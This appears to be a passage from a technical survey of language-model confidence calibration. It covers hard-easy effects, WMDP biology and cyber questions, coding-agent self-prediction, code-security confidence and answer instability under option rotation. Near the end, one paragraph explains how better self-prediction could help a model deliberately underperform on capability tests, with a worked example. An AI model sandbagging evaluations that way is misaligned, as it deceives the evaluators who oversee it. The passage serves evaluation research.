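| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 98.0% | +1.5 | 97.6% | 95.4% | −2.2 |
| o3 | 96.5% | 81.5% | −15.0 | 98.1% | 82.7% | −15.4 |

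GPT-4o was nearly as confident about the logic puzzles as about the science trivia, although it got only about a third of the puzzles right. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 solved almost all the puzzles, and neither was badly overconfident about them. So overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are for the model being tested, and a category that made one model overconfident may not have that effect on its successor. The logic results come from only 86 questions, but the differences are far larger than sampling error.

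Logic puzzles and trivia differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. It gives a model a person's sex and current age and asks it to estimate their age at death. The model also states the probability that its estimate is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculate the real probability from US life tables. On the hardest version, within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5%, while the real probability was 92.0%.

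Reasoning models adjusted their confidence to difficulty much better than ordinary chat models did. For each ten-point drop in the best achievable score on LifeEval questions, overconfidence rose by about 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 in the chat models. Some of the reasoning models probably knew the life tables from training, since their explanations cited specific values, but the effect persisted when the researchers excluded answers that showed signs of this. None of the researchers' question sets covers biosecurity or cyber, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

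### How insensitivity to difficulty separates categories

Confidence usually falls as questions get harder, but by less than accuracy does. A simple model shows what this does to the categories in an audit. Let $a_k$ be a model's accuracy in category $k$ and $c_k$ its mean confidence there, and suppose that confidence follows a straight line:

$$c_k = a^* + b\,(a_k - a^*)$$

The slope $b$ measures sensitivity to difficulty. It is 1 if confidence falls as fast as accuracy and 0 if confidence never changes. At the accuracy $a^*$, confidence and accuracy are equal. Subtracting $a_k$ from both sides gives the signed gap:

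$$G_k = c_k - a_k = (1-b)(a^* - a_k)$$

With a slope below 1, the model is overconfident in every category where its accuracy is below $a^*$ and underconfident in every category where its accuracy is above it. The difference between two categories depends only on the slope and on their accuracies:

$$G_1 - G_2 = (1-b)(a_2 - a_1)$$

A line plotting confidence against accuracy through LifeEval's hardest and easiest results has a slope of 0.56, with confidence equal to accuracy at about 66%. With that slope, a category with accuracy 20 points lower than another has a signed gap (confidence minus accuracy) about 9 points higher. This can happen even if the model has no special weakness in the subject.

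If a model's confidence stays the same as its accuracy changes (a slope of zero), its overconfidence rises by one point for every point of accuracy lost. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) found nearly this pattern in Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model's average stated confidence was 99.9% both on ARC, a set of school science questions, where it got 92% right, and on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions, where it got 60% right. Its overconfidence therefore rose from 8 to 40 points. Ghosh and Panday also argue that less competent models are more overconfident. But that claim relies heavily on Kimi K2, which scored 6.6% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%, probably because the program that read its answers failed.

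Flat confidence still appears in newer models. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol reported confidence between 90 and 100 for almost all its answers to document questions. Claude Fable 5 varied its confidence more. It was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

Jev seems to be more sensitive to difficulty, at least on WMDP. Its accuracy was 21.8 points lower on cyber than on biology. Its ECEs imply that its mean confidence was at least 81.6% in biology and at most 66.7% in cyber, a drop of at least 14.9 points, or 0.68 points for each point of accuracy lost. Because its confidence fell along with its accuracy, its ECE could be low on both sets despite the difference in accuracy.

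Michael and colleagues treat confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy to explain why it varies only weakly with question difficulty. A model that can't gauge a question's difficulty does best to report close to its usual confidence, which is too high for hard questions and too low for easy ones. They add that a model may not detect that it lacks a relevant fact.

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this explanation in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* They defined the difficulty of a maths problem as the share of other models that got it wrong, and compared it with several signals from the model they were studying. The average uncertainty of the model's tokens had a correlation of only about 0.25 with difficulty, compared with about 0.55 for its tendency to change its answer when the problem was reworded. Among problems the model solved, the correlation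 for token uncertainty was only 0.14. A model's behaviour can therefore contain information about difficulty that its token probabilities mostly lack. These results concern maths, and tokens in a long solution may behave differently from the probability of a single answer letter.

An auditor who labels questions "hard" because the audited model got them wrong will accidentally create a hard–easy effect. LifeEval avoids this by using life tables to set question difficulty.

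### Biology and chemistry questions

None of these studies of generative models used WMDP or the Virology Capabilities Test, so the closest evidence comes from ordinary science exams. Xu and colleagues tested models on high-school, college and expert questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The high-school and college questions came from MMLU, and the expert questions came from GPQA, which was written by people who had or were working towards a doctorate. The models are old, but few studies vary both subject and difficulty. The table shows the results when the researchers asked for an answer and a confidence figure in the same reply.

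| Subject and level | GPT-4o: accuracy | GPT-4o: ECE | Claude 3 Sonnet: accuracy | Claude 3 Sonnet: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high school | 94.8% | 0.029 | 89.7% | 0.023 |
| Biology, college | 95.7% | 0.040 | 87.1% | 0.042 |
| Biology, expert | 68.6% | 0.201 | 47.1% | 0.399 |
| Chemistry, high school | 79.0% | 0.125 | 59.5% | 0.309 |
| Chemistry, college | 59.0% | 0.311 | 54.0% | 0.359 |
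| Chemistry, expert | 35.0% | 0.485 | 32.2% | 0.518 |

Assuming all of GPT-4o's miscalibration in chemistry was overconfidence, its mean confidence fell from 91.5% on high-school questions to 83.5% on expert ones, while its accuracy fell by 44 points. Its confidence therefore fell by only about 0.18 points for each point of accuracy it lost.

At every level, both models were better calibrated in biology than in chemistry, and they also got more of the biology questions right. Most of the difference in calibration is probably due to difficulty, because calibration also got much worse within biology once the questions became hard. Reporting only ECE by subject might therefore make it look as if the models have a particular problem with chemistry. To separate the effects of subject and difficulty, an auditor can compare subjects on questions that are about equally difficult for the model, or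 check whether a subject's calibration gap is larger than the model's accuracy in that subject would predict.

Other science results fit this pattern. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested stated confidence in three small open models and found an ECE of 0.01 to 0.02 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.13 to 0.38 on GPQA. In *I-CALM* (2026), GPT-4o mini had an ECE of about 0.13 to 0.15 on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with similar results for stated confidence and token probabilities. Its calibration was notably worse in law and engineering. Rewording the prompt made little difference within a subject, so the differences between subjects probably don't come from the wording of one prompt.

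If the same pattern holds for dangerous knowledge, a recent model could look well calibrated on WMDP's biology questions, where several models now score around 80%, but be badly overconfident on the Virology Capabilities Test. An evaluator who used only the easier WMDP questions would then trust the model's confidence on specialist virology too much. This prediction extrapolates from results in other subjects, and an auditor could check it by running both tests on the same model.

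### Expert exams

Han and colleagues reported these results in April 2025 for four OpenAI models on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts. The last column shows the calibration error the same answers would have had if the confidence figures were random numbers between 0 and 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration error | Error with random confidence |
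|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

The calibration error of o3 is less than half that of o1, but no better than random confidence scores would give. On a test where a model gets most questions wrong, lowering its confidence on every answer improves its calibration score, even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Han and colleagues found no clear relationship between o3's confidence and its accuracy on these questions. The model was underconfident on easy maths problems, so its lower confidence was partly a general tendency. They gave no results by subject, so calibration on the biology and chemistry questions could be better or worse than the average.

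*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that most models on this exam still had calibration errors above 70%. It also describes a model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence, which would be perfectly calibrated but still fill its replies with false statements. Audits that use very hard questions therefore need to report accuracy and AUROC alongside calibration.

### Differences that difficulty does not explain

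Difficulty alone does not explain how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models for answers and stated confidence on 1,500 MMLU questions, divided equally among six groups of subjects. The average AUROC, which measures this separation, was highest for applied and professional subjects (0.750) and lowest for natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning (0.655). The applied and professional questions also had the lowest average accuracy.

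In biology and chemistry audits, stated confidence may be less useful than elsewhere for deciding which answers to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro is an extreme case. Its AUROC was 0.712 overall and 0.889 on applied subjects, but 0.485 on natural science, which is no better than chance.

The study's average order across 33 models is fairly reliable, but most of its results for single models are much less certain. When Cacioli split the questions into random halves, a model's pattern of strengths and weaknesses in one half correlated at only 0.16 with its pattern in the other. AUROC compares errors with right answers, and half of the combinations of model and subject group contained 20 errors or fewer. An audit of one model needs more errors per subject than this.

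In the first version of the study, Cacioli described GPT-oss-120B's confidence as anomalous because of a processing fault. The program had failed to read 980 of the model's 1,500 confidence figures and had entered 50 for each of them. The AUROC was 0.530 with those entries and 0.800 without them.

Models can also lower their confidence when a question is obviously hard. ffrench-Constant and colleagues included questions whose answers nobody could know, and the best-calibrated models were modestly underconfident on them, as was the human tester. Another model was slightly underconfident on them too, but it was severely overconfident on spatial and word-lookup questions, which caused most of its miscalibration. Perhaps spatial and word-lookup questions look easier than they are. A hazardous specialist question could also cause overconfidence if it uses familiar terms but depends on a detail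 the model never learned.

### Cyber questions

Evidence on generative models is thinner for cyber than for biology. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma, 2025) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral on information about hacking groups. In one task, the models read 350 real reports and extracted details such as the group's name and the vulnerabilities it had used. In the other, they got only a group's name and had to recall facts such as its country of origin and goals, which is closer to a WMDP question.

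Mezzi and colleagues measured confidence using token probabilities and concluded that the models were overconfident on both tasks. Providing examples or further training on the task helped only partly. The reports averaged about 3,000 words, while earlier studies with better results had used single sentences or short paragraphs. Overconfidence on the longer texts fits the hard–easy effect, although long reports also mention other groups and attacks that a model can mistake for the right answer. *From Unreliable to Usable* (2026), a preregistered follow-up on the same reports, treats calibration, consistency across repeated outputs and how well confidence ranks answers as separate quantities. For example, a model could repeat the same wrong group name every time and still give it lower confidence than its correct answers.

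## Confidence on coding and cyber tasks

Unlike a multiple-choice question, a coding or cyber task can take dozens of steps. The model works as an agent, running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. It can revise its estimate of its chance of success along the way. At the end, a scoring program checks whether it succeeded, often by running tests that the model hasn't seen.

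### From single steps to a finished task

Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence in each, so it is perfectly calibrated on individual steps. If the steps fail independently, it completes the whole task 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If they always fail together, it succeeds 90% of the time. If no two steps ever fail in the same run, it never succeeds, because every run contains exactly one failure.

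For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact relation:

$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The correlation between step outcomes, $\rho$, can't be calculated from the confidence figures for the separate steps. In ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, the steps tended to succeed or fail together in both models tested, so multiplying the success rates made the agents look less reliable than they were. Multiplying also assumes that one failed step ruins the task, which is wrong for an agent that notices a mistake and tries again. An auditor should therefore ask for the probability that the whole task will succeed and compare it with the final result.

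If the auditor asks for a model's confidence several times during a task, each point needs its own calibration score, because early underconfidence can cancel later overconfidence in a pooled score. Lin and colleagues followed four models for up to 50 steps and found that pooling hid late overconfidence, although sampling error explained most of the raw difference between the worst stage and the pooled score. The models' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

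The scoring program can also be wrong. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) describes one experiment in which GPT-4o-mini's programs failed mainly because their output lacked a final line break. Like a wrong label, a test that rejects working code makes a model look more overconfident than it is.

### Predicting success before and during coding tasks

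*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on whether models can predict their own success. In the first, Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before attempting it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task before giving their estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, while the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

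In the second experiment, a model received nine coding job offers in a row and could decline any of them. Each accepted job paid $1 for correct code and charged $1 for incorrect code. If the true chance of success is $p$, accepting earns $2p-1$ dollars on average. A model that overstates its chances by 0.2 and accepts every job it rates above 0.5 will take jobs with a true chance of success as low as 0.3, where it loses an average of 40 cents per job.

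Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so a model that accepted every offer would earn nothing, and one that predicted its success perfectly would earn 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1's estimates barely changed as its failures accumulated, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more cautious without getting better at telling which tasks it could solve. The instructions also helped it by telling every model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

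The models' decisions closely followed the probabilities they stated. This suggests that the stated probabilities reflected the estimates the models acted on, and that the poor decisions came mostly from estimates that were too high.

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude configurations worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. They could make up to 70 tool calls per task and estimated their chance of success after each call. All were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. AUROC was significantly higher at the end of the work than after the first step for only four of the ten. The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first because their confidence grew quickly on tasks they would solve, then fell as their confidence slowly grew on tasks they would fail.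 Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

### Tests on newer coding agents

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 harder problems from SWE-bench Pro. All three models have since been succeeded by newer ones. For each task, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success without being able to run the code. It made estimates before the work began, after reading the finished code, and after reading the code with instructions to look for bugs.

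| Model | Success rate | Gap before | Gap after | Gap after bug search | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | +0.35 | +0.39 | +0.26 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | +0.77 | +0.55 | +0.40 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | +0.37 | +0.34 | +0.20 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Seeing the finished code did not help the models tell good solutions from bad ones. AUROC was, if anything, lower than before the work, but each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the differences could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that plausible-looking code reassures the reviewing agent. Predictions were also unreliable when the models agreed. Before starting, all three made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

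Searching for bugs reduced overconfidence in every model. GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence fell about equally on good and bad code, so ordinary recalibration could achieve as much. Kaddour and colleagues report that recalibration cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. A perfectly calibrated model would usually score higher than that on 100 tasks (about 0.04, even with every answer in one bin), so they probably fitted and tested the correction on the same tasks. The other two models' confidence fell more on bad code, which suggests that the search found real problems, but these differences were not significant.

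Estimates made during the work fell over time, unlike those of the Sonnet models in the earlier study. Claude Opus 4.5's average confidence was 0.58 a quarter of the way through, 0.37 at halfway and 0.17 at three quarters. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.21, but its AUROC dropped from 0.62 to 0.52. Its confidence fell on nearly every task, whether or not the agent went on to succeed, and the average simply passed the actual success rate of 27% as it fell. It's unclear why the trends differ, because the studies used different tasks and models, and Barkan and colleagues questioned the working agent itself.

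### Confidence in the security of generated code

Code can work and still be insecure. Siddiq and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next each write 12,000 programs for 100 security-sensitive Python tasks. In a separate call, each model gave the probability that its program was secure, assuming the program passed its functional tests, which check that it does its job. The researchers counted a program as secure only if it passed those tests and withstood a test attack.

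The confidence and the outcome therefore refer to different things. The model estimates the chance that a working program is secure, but the score also counts every broken program as a failure:

$$P(\text{works and secure}) = P(\text{works}) \times P(\text{secure} \mid \text{works})$$

Of GPT-4o-mini's programs, 35.6% worked and 14.0% both worked and were secure, so about 39% of the working programs were secure. If the model had correctly answered 0.39 every time, it would still have looked overconfident by 0.25 (0.39 minus 0.14).

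Siddiq and colleagues also calculated ECE for the working programs alone. This is the fairer test, because the assumption in the prompt holds for those programs, though they present it as a way of improving calibration.

| Model | Working | Working and secure | Secure among working | ECE, all programs | ECE, working programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 14.0% | 39% | 0.464 | 0.294 |
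| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 16.8% | 31% | 0.252 | 0.153 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14.0% | 6.2% | 44% | 0.413 | 0.286 |

All three models were still poorly calibrated on working programs. Their exact expected calibration errors (ECEs) are uncertain because the study elsewhere reports different values (0.41, 0.16 and 0.24) for the same models on the same tasks.

The study's "False Trust" rate is the share of all programs that were insecure despite a confidence of at least 0.8. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 33.9%. The discussion treats this as the error rate among confident answers, but that rate must be much higher. Secure programs made up 14.0% of the total, so even if all of them had received high confidence, 71% of the confident answers would have been errors. With the lower set of figures, the error rate would still be at least 55%. These errors include broken programs as well as vulnerable ones.

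Other sources of confidence did not solve the problem. Token probabilities gave an ECE of about 0.80, since they measure how predictable the code is rather than whether it is correct. A method based on repeated samples had an ECE near zero, but only because the researchers calculated the confidence from the test results.

The models were even worse calibrated about whether their code worked than about whether it was secure, with ECEs of roughly 0.57, 0.43 and 0.77. Siddiq and colleagues suggest this is because insecure patterns are visible in the code, while failures often depend on details of the system that runs it. The models may also simply have stated lower confidence for security. The study does not report AUROC, which would help distinguish these explanations.

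Calibration was worse on 125 tasks in which the models had to fix vulnerabilities in real software projects. ECE was between 0.70 and 0.73, and GPT-4o-mini gave at least 0.8 confidence to nearly every patch that failed. Many patches did not build, so the project could no longer be turned into a running program. Among the patches that did build, ECE was still about 0.5 for all three models.

Using low confidence to select programs for automatic repair also worked poorly. When the models tried to fix programs whose recalibrated confidence was below 0.5, at most 2.4% became secure. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-Coder-Next also broke about 70% of the programs that had worked.

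### Severity grades

Security teams grade each reported weakness, from informational to critical, to decide what to fix first. A grade implies confidence about how much harm the evidence demonstrates, but generative models tend to grade by the type of weakness instead, according to *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (dos Santos, 2026). The paper, which is about software that tests systems for weaknesses with their owners' permission, proposes having Jev judge whether a finding is real and distribute probability across ordered levels of impact.

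The argument for calibration here is sound. Let $p$ be the probability that a finding is real, and suppose that a human review costs $c_r$, a false report $c_f$ and a missed weakness $c_m$. Reporting without review has an expected cost of $(1-p)c_f$, and discarding has one of $p\,c_m$. When reviews are relatively cheap, the best rule is to

$$\text{report if } p > 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_f}, \qquad \text{discard if } p < \frac{c_r}{c_m}$$

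and review everything in between. With costs of 1, 10 and 20, the software would report findings above 0.9 and discard those below 0.05. If the model said 0.95 when the true chance was 0.7, each unreviewed report would cost 3 on average, three times as much as a review.

The paper argues for calibration but does not measure it on security findings. The software rated five findings critical in one run without Jev and two in one run with it. A single run of each kind can't separate Jev's effect from chance, and without independently graded findings, fewer critical ratings could mean better grading or missed dangers. Dos Santos acknowledges that a proper test needs labelled findings.

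The paper also cites an ECE of 0.246 that TypeSafe published for Jev on its own evaluation set, far above the 0.034 in the September audit. The two figures come from different tasks, and neither measures how well Jev grades severity.

In one case, a weakness that exposed an administrator's password received a low grade because the software had recorded the evidence in a field that the grading step did not read. After a correction, the grade rose to critical. An auditor therefore has to check what evidence the model received as well as its probabilities. Specialists could grade the same evidence without seeing the model's grades, and the auditor could then test each cut-off, such as "high or worse", as a yes-or-no question.

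### How far the results carry over to offensive cyber tasks

None of these studies asked models to predict their own success at attacking a system, and Barkan and colleagues leave dangerous-capability tasks to future work. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) covers cyber benchmarks, but it asked models to estimate the success rates of other agents.

Overconfidence on coding tasks probably carries over to cyber tasks, at least those a model often fails. It appeared in every coding study, and in the espionage campaign described earlier, Claude's claims about credentials that did not work fit the pattern. The size of the gap between confidence and success rate is much less likely to carry over, because it can't exceed the failure rate. A model that completes 90% of a set of cyber tasks can be overconfident by at most 0.10 on average, while the coding agents above failed about two-thirds of their tasks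 or more.

Coding and cyber tasks also differ in the feedback agents get. In many cyber exercises, the agent can obtain a hidden piece of text only by succeeding, so an agent that finds it has good reason to be certain it succeeded. Coding agents rarely see the tests used to grade their work. Findings about confidence estimates made before an attempt are therefore more likely to carry over between the two than findings about estimates made afterwards.

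Some cyber tests also give partial credit, so it is less clear what a confidence figure refers to. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan and Vízner, 2026), ten models attempted ten exercises, and the best reached 35% of the checkpoints on average. A model with that score could have completed several exercises or none, so an auditor has to ask separately how confident the model is of finishing and of reaching each checkpoint. An automated judge also assigned the checkpoints from the agents' logs, and any mistakes it made would be counted as the model's. With only ten exercises, the margin of error on the signed gap between confidence and success could be as large as 0.31.

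Better self-prediction could make a model more dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that a failed action during an attack can alert the defenders, so an agent that can predict which actions will fail is more useful to an attacker. Better self-prediction could also make deliberate underperformance on a capability test harder to detect, by helping the model hit its intended score. Suppose a model expects to get 80 of 100 questions right and aims for a score of 50 by deliberately failing 30 of those 80, chosen at random. If it can really answer only 60 of the 80, and none of the other 20, it will score about 38. Evaluators would notice a score well below the target more easily.

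## What changes when the same question is asked again

Most of the audits described so far score one answer per question. If the auditor asks a question again, the model may choose a different option or report a different confidence. In an identical repeat, the auditor sends the same prompt, so any difference is run-to-run variation in the model or the vendor's system. In an option rotation, the auditor reorders the answer options, which can also cause a difference.

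### How to measure each

The auditor sends every question several times with the same text and settings, and counts the questions that receive more than one answer. The auditor should spread the repeats across the whole run, because a brief fault on the vendor's side could otherwise affect every repeat of one question. Turning off a generative model's random sampling does not remove all variation. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), models that always picked the most likely next token still switched between right and wrong answers in 0.2% to 4.9% of comparisons between runs.

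In option rotation, the auditor sends a four-option question in the orders ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, so that each option appears once in every position. The auditor matches each answer and probability to the option's text, since the first option is different each time. The auditor has to leave out or rewrite questions with options such as "both A and C". Four options can appear in 24 orders, so four rotations give only a lower limit on how many answers depend on order.

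Each rotation is also a new call, so the answer may change because of run-to-run variation alone. The auditor therefore needs a control that repeats the identical question the same number of times, because more calls give an answer more chances to change. If a model gives its usual answer nine times in ten and one particular wrong answer otherwise, two calls will differ 18% of the time, and four calls will include both answers 34% of the time.

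### The Jev experiment

Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares sent Jev all 3,260 biology and cyber questions from WMDP in four rotations and, separately, in four identical calls.

| Question set | Answer changed across identical calls | Answer changed across rotations | Range of accuracy across rotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Cyber | 9.2% | 37.4% | 0.8 points |
| WMDP-Bio | 2.4% | 10.6% | 1.3 points |

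When the answer options are rotated, about a quarter of the changed answers in each subject are due to run-to-run variation and the rest to option order. The split is approximate because some answers would have changed for either reason. In a second experiment, 500 questions from each set were each asked three times in each of the four option orders. On the cyber questions, 7.8% of answers changed between runs with the same order, and 37.8% changed between different orders.

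More than a third of the cyber answers changed when the same question was asked again, but accuracy hardly moved because about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

Part of the instability comes from a bias toward whichever option is listed first. Jev chose the first option on 34.8% of the cyber questions, although that option was correct on only 26.6%. Among answers with a top probability below 0.5, the figures were 42.5% and 21.8%. At 0.9 and above, the bias disappeared, so it probably does not explain Jev's confident errors on cyber. The bias remained when the option letters were replaced with symbols that have no natural order, which suggests that it depends mainly on position. Jev showed no clear position bias on the biology questions.

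Generative models' correctness also varies more when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* tested four models on three question sets, with seven equivalent wordings of each question and five samples per wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the rates were 17.2% for different wordings and 6.6% for the same wording. In the remaining combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so its correctness could hardly vary.

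### Averaging over presentations

If a model favours whichever option is listed first, averaging its probabilities over all rotations of the options can cancel the bias. Suppose a model would give the correct one of two options a probability of 0.55 without this bias, but listing an option first raises its probability by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1. The correct option gets 0.45 when listed second, so the model chooses wrongly, and 0.65 when listed first. The average is 0.55, which gives the correct choice.

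Averaging four rotations raised Jev's cyber accuracy from 63.3% to 67.1%, a gain of 3.8 points (interval 2.4 to 5.3). Averaging four identical calls gained 0.5 points, which could be chance, even though it used the same number of calls. A majority vote over the four rotations reached only 65.2%, presumably because a vote counts a narrow preference as much as a strong one. On biology, where few answers changed, averaging rotations gained 0.5 points, which could also be chance.

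Most of the cyber gain came from uncertain answers. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares averaged rotations only for the 40% of questions on which Jev was least confident, accuracy reached 67.0% with an average of 2.2 calls per question. Averaging them for the same number of randomly chosen questions gave 64.8%.

Averaging changes calibration as well as accuracy. The top probability of an average is never higher than the average of the separate top probabilities, so mean confidence stays the same or falls. Jev's mean confidence on cyber was at most 66.7% in the main run. If it was similar in the other orders, it would be no higher after averaging, which is slightly below the new accuracy of 67.1%. Jev would then not be overconfident on average, and might be underconfident. An auditor therefore has to recompute the calibration scores if the deployed system averages its answers.

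### Why unstable answers are wrong more often

On the cyber questions, 62.5% of the answers that changed when the options were rotated were wrong in the original order, compared with 21.3% of those that never changed. A similar difference would appear even if option order had no effect, so this one does not show that instability causes errors.

If a model knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, asking each question four times will produce the same answer every time on an average of only one in 64 of the questions it doesn't know. Its ignorance causes both the instability and the errors, so nearly all its unstable answers are guesses, three-quarters of them wrong, while nearly all its stable answers are right.

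Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares simulated a null model that matched Jev's accuracy and consistency but had no preference for any position. On cyber, the null model's unstable answers were wrong 5.43 times as often as its stable ones, compared with 2.93 times for Jev. On biology, the ratios were 10.03 for the null model and 4.64 for Jev. The link between instability and error is therefore weaker in Jev's answers than in the null model's, and it can't show that unstable presentation caused the errors.

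The averaging experiment better shows how much option order matters, because it changes the presentation and measures the effect. Averaging lowered the 36.7% error rate by a net 3.8 points, or about a tenth of the errors.

### Why repeats are not new questions

An auditor who asks 50 questions four times each has 200 answers, but far less information than 200 different questions would provide. If the model gets a question right once, it will probably get it right again. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the results of two repeats of the same question. For $n$ questions asked $m$ times each, the variance of the measured accuracy is $1+(m-1)\rho$ times what it would be for $nm$ independent answers. The effective sample size is therefore

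$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If an auditor asks 50 questions four times each, and repeated answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.9, the effective sample size is 200 / 3.7, or about 54. More repeats could not raise it above 50 / 0.9, or about 56. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about 12 percentage points, but an auditor who treated all 200 answers as independent would report about 6.

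The auditor can estimate the correlation from the repeats. If $a$ is accuracy and $d$ is the share of pairs of repeats in which one answer is right and the other wrong, then

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d}{2a(1-a)}$$

At 70% accuracy, a correlation of 0.9 between the correctness of repeated answers means only 4.2% of pairs of answers to the same question differ in correctness. A correlation that suits one model may not suit another. *CogGym* (2026), which compares models with people on cognitive tasks, found that repeated samples from Claude Opus had 10% of the variability found among human participants, while those from GPT-5.2 had 72%. In the bootstrap, all repeats of a question form one group, as do questions that share a template.

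Repeated attempts at one task also tell us little about how reliably an agent would perform on other tasks. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model broke into a company network simulated by UK AISI in all 12 attempts. The Wilson interval for its failure rate on that network runs from 0 to 24%. Because all 12 attempts were on the same network, they count as only one sample of company networks in general.

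Repeats are more useful for identifying which individual questions are hard for a model. *Measured or Real?* (2026) tested 15 models on 2,365 school science questions in 32 configurations, which varied the wording, the option order and the number of worked examples. It then measured how reliably the results identified the hard questions for each model, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reliability was never above 0.65 for a single configuration, but averaging all 32 raised it to at least 0.85 for every model that did better than chance. If an auditor picks out "hard" questions after asking each one once, the selection is therefore partly due to chance.

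### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models get easy questions right every time. It has 544 prompts, grouped into families of four closely related variants. One prompt shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the mugs in front have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right in a single attempt, and solved every family of prompts at least once. When a family counted only if the model succeeded consistently, their average fell to 85.8%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) attributes the highest score on this measure, 92.4%, to GPT-6.2 Astra.

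Combining several attempts would probably produce much of that drop by itself. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The scores also exaggerate how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries. Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* invites the public to add everyday questions that models still get wrong, which will make later scores harder to compare with the first ones. Visual perception was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, but it matters little for text questions about biology or cyber.

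Consistency is also different from calibration. A model that is right on three attempts in four and reports a confidence of 0.75 each time is perfectly calibrated, but it would usually fail a test that requires four right answers in a row. In a dangerous-capability domain, an attacker who can check each attempt may need only one success, so a low consistency score would be weak evidence that the model is safe.

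### Errors that repetition exposes and errors it misses

Asking a model the same question several times and checking whether its answers agree can reveal errors that its stated confidence does not. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a small Apple model that app developers can run on users' devices. Its stated confidence on factual questions averaged 98.8%, whether it was right or wrong. A classifier given 15 visible features of its confident answers, such as length and hedging, could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones.

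Agreement among five samples predicted correctness much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.749 compared with 0.529 on factual questions, and 0.789 compared with 0.519 on school maths. When the researchers withheld answers on which the samples disagreed, the accuracy of the answers given rose from 43% to 83%.

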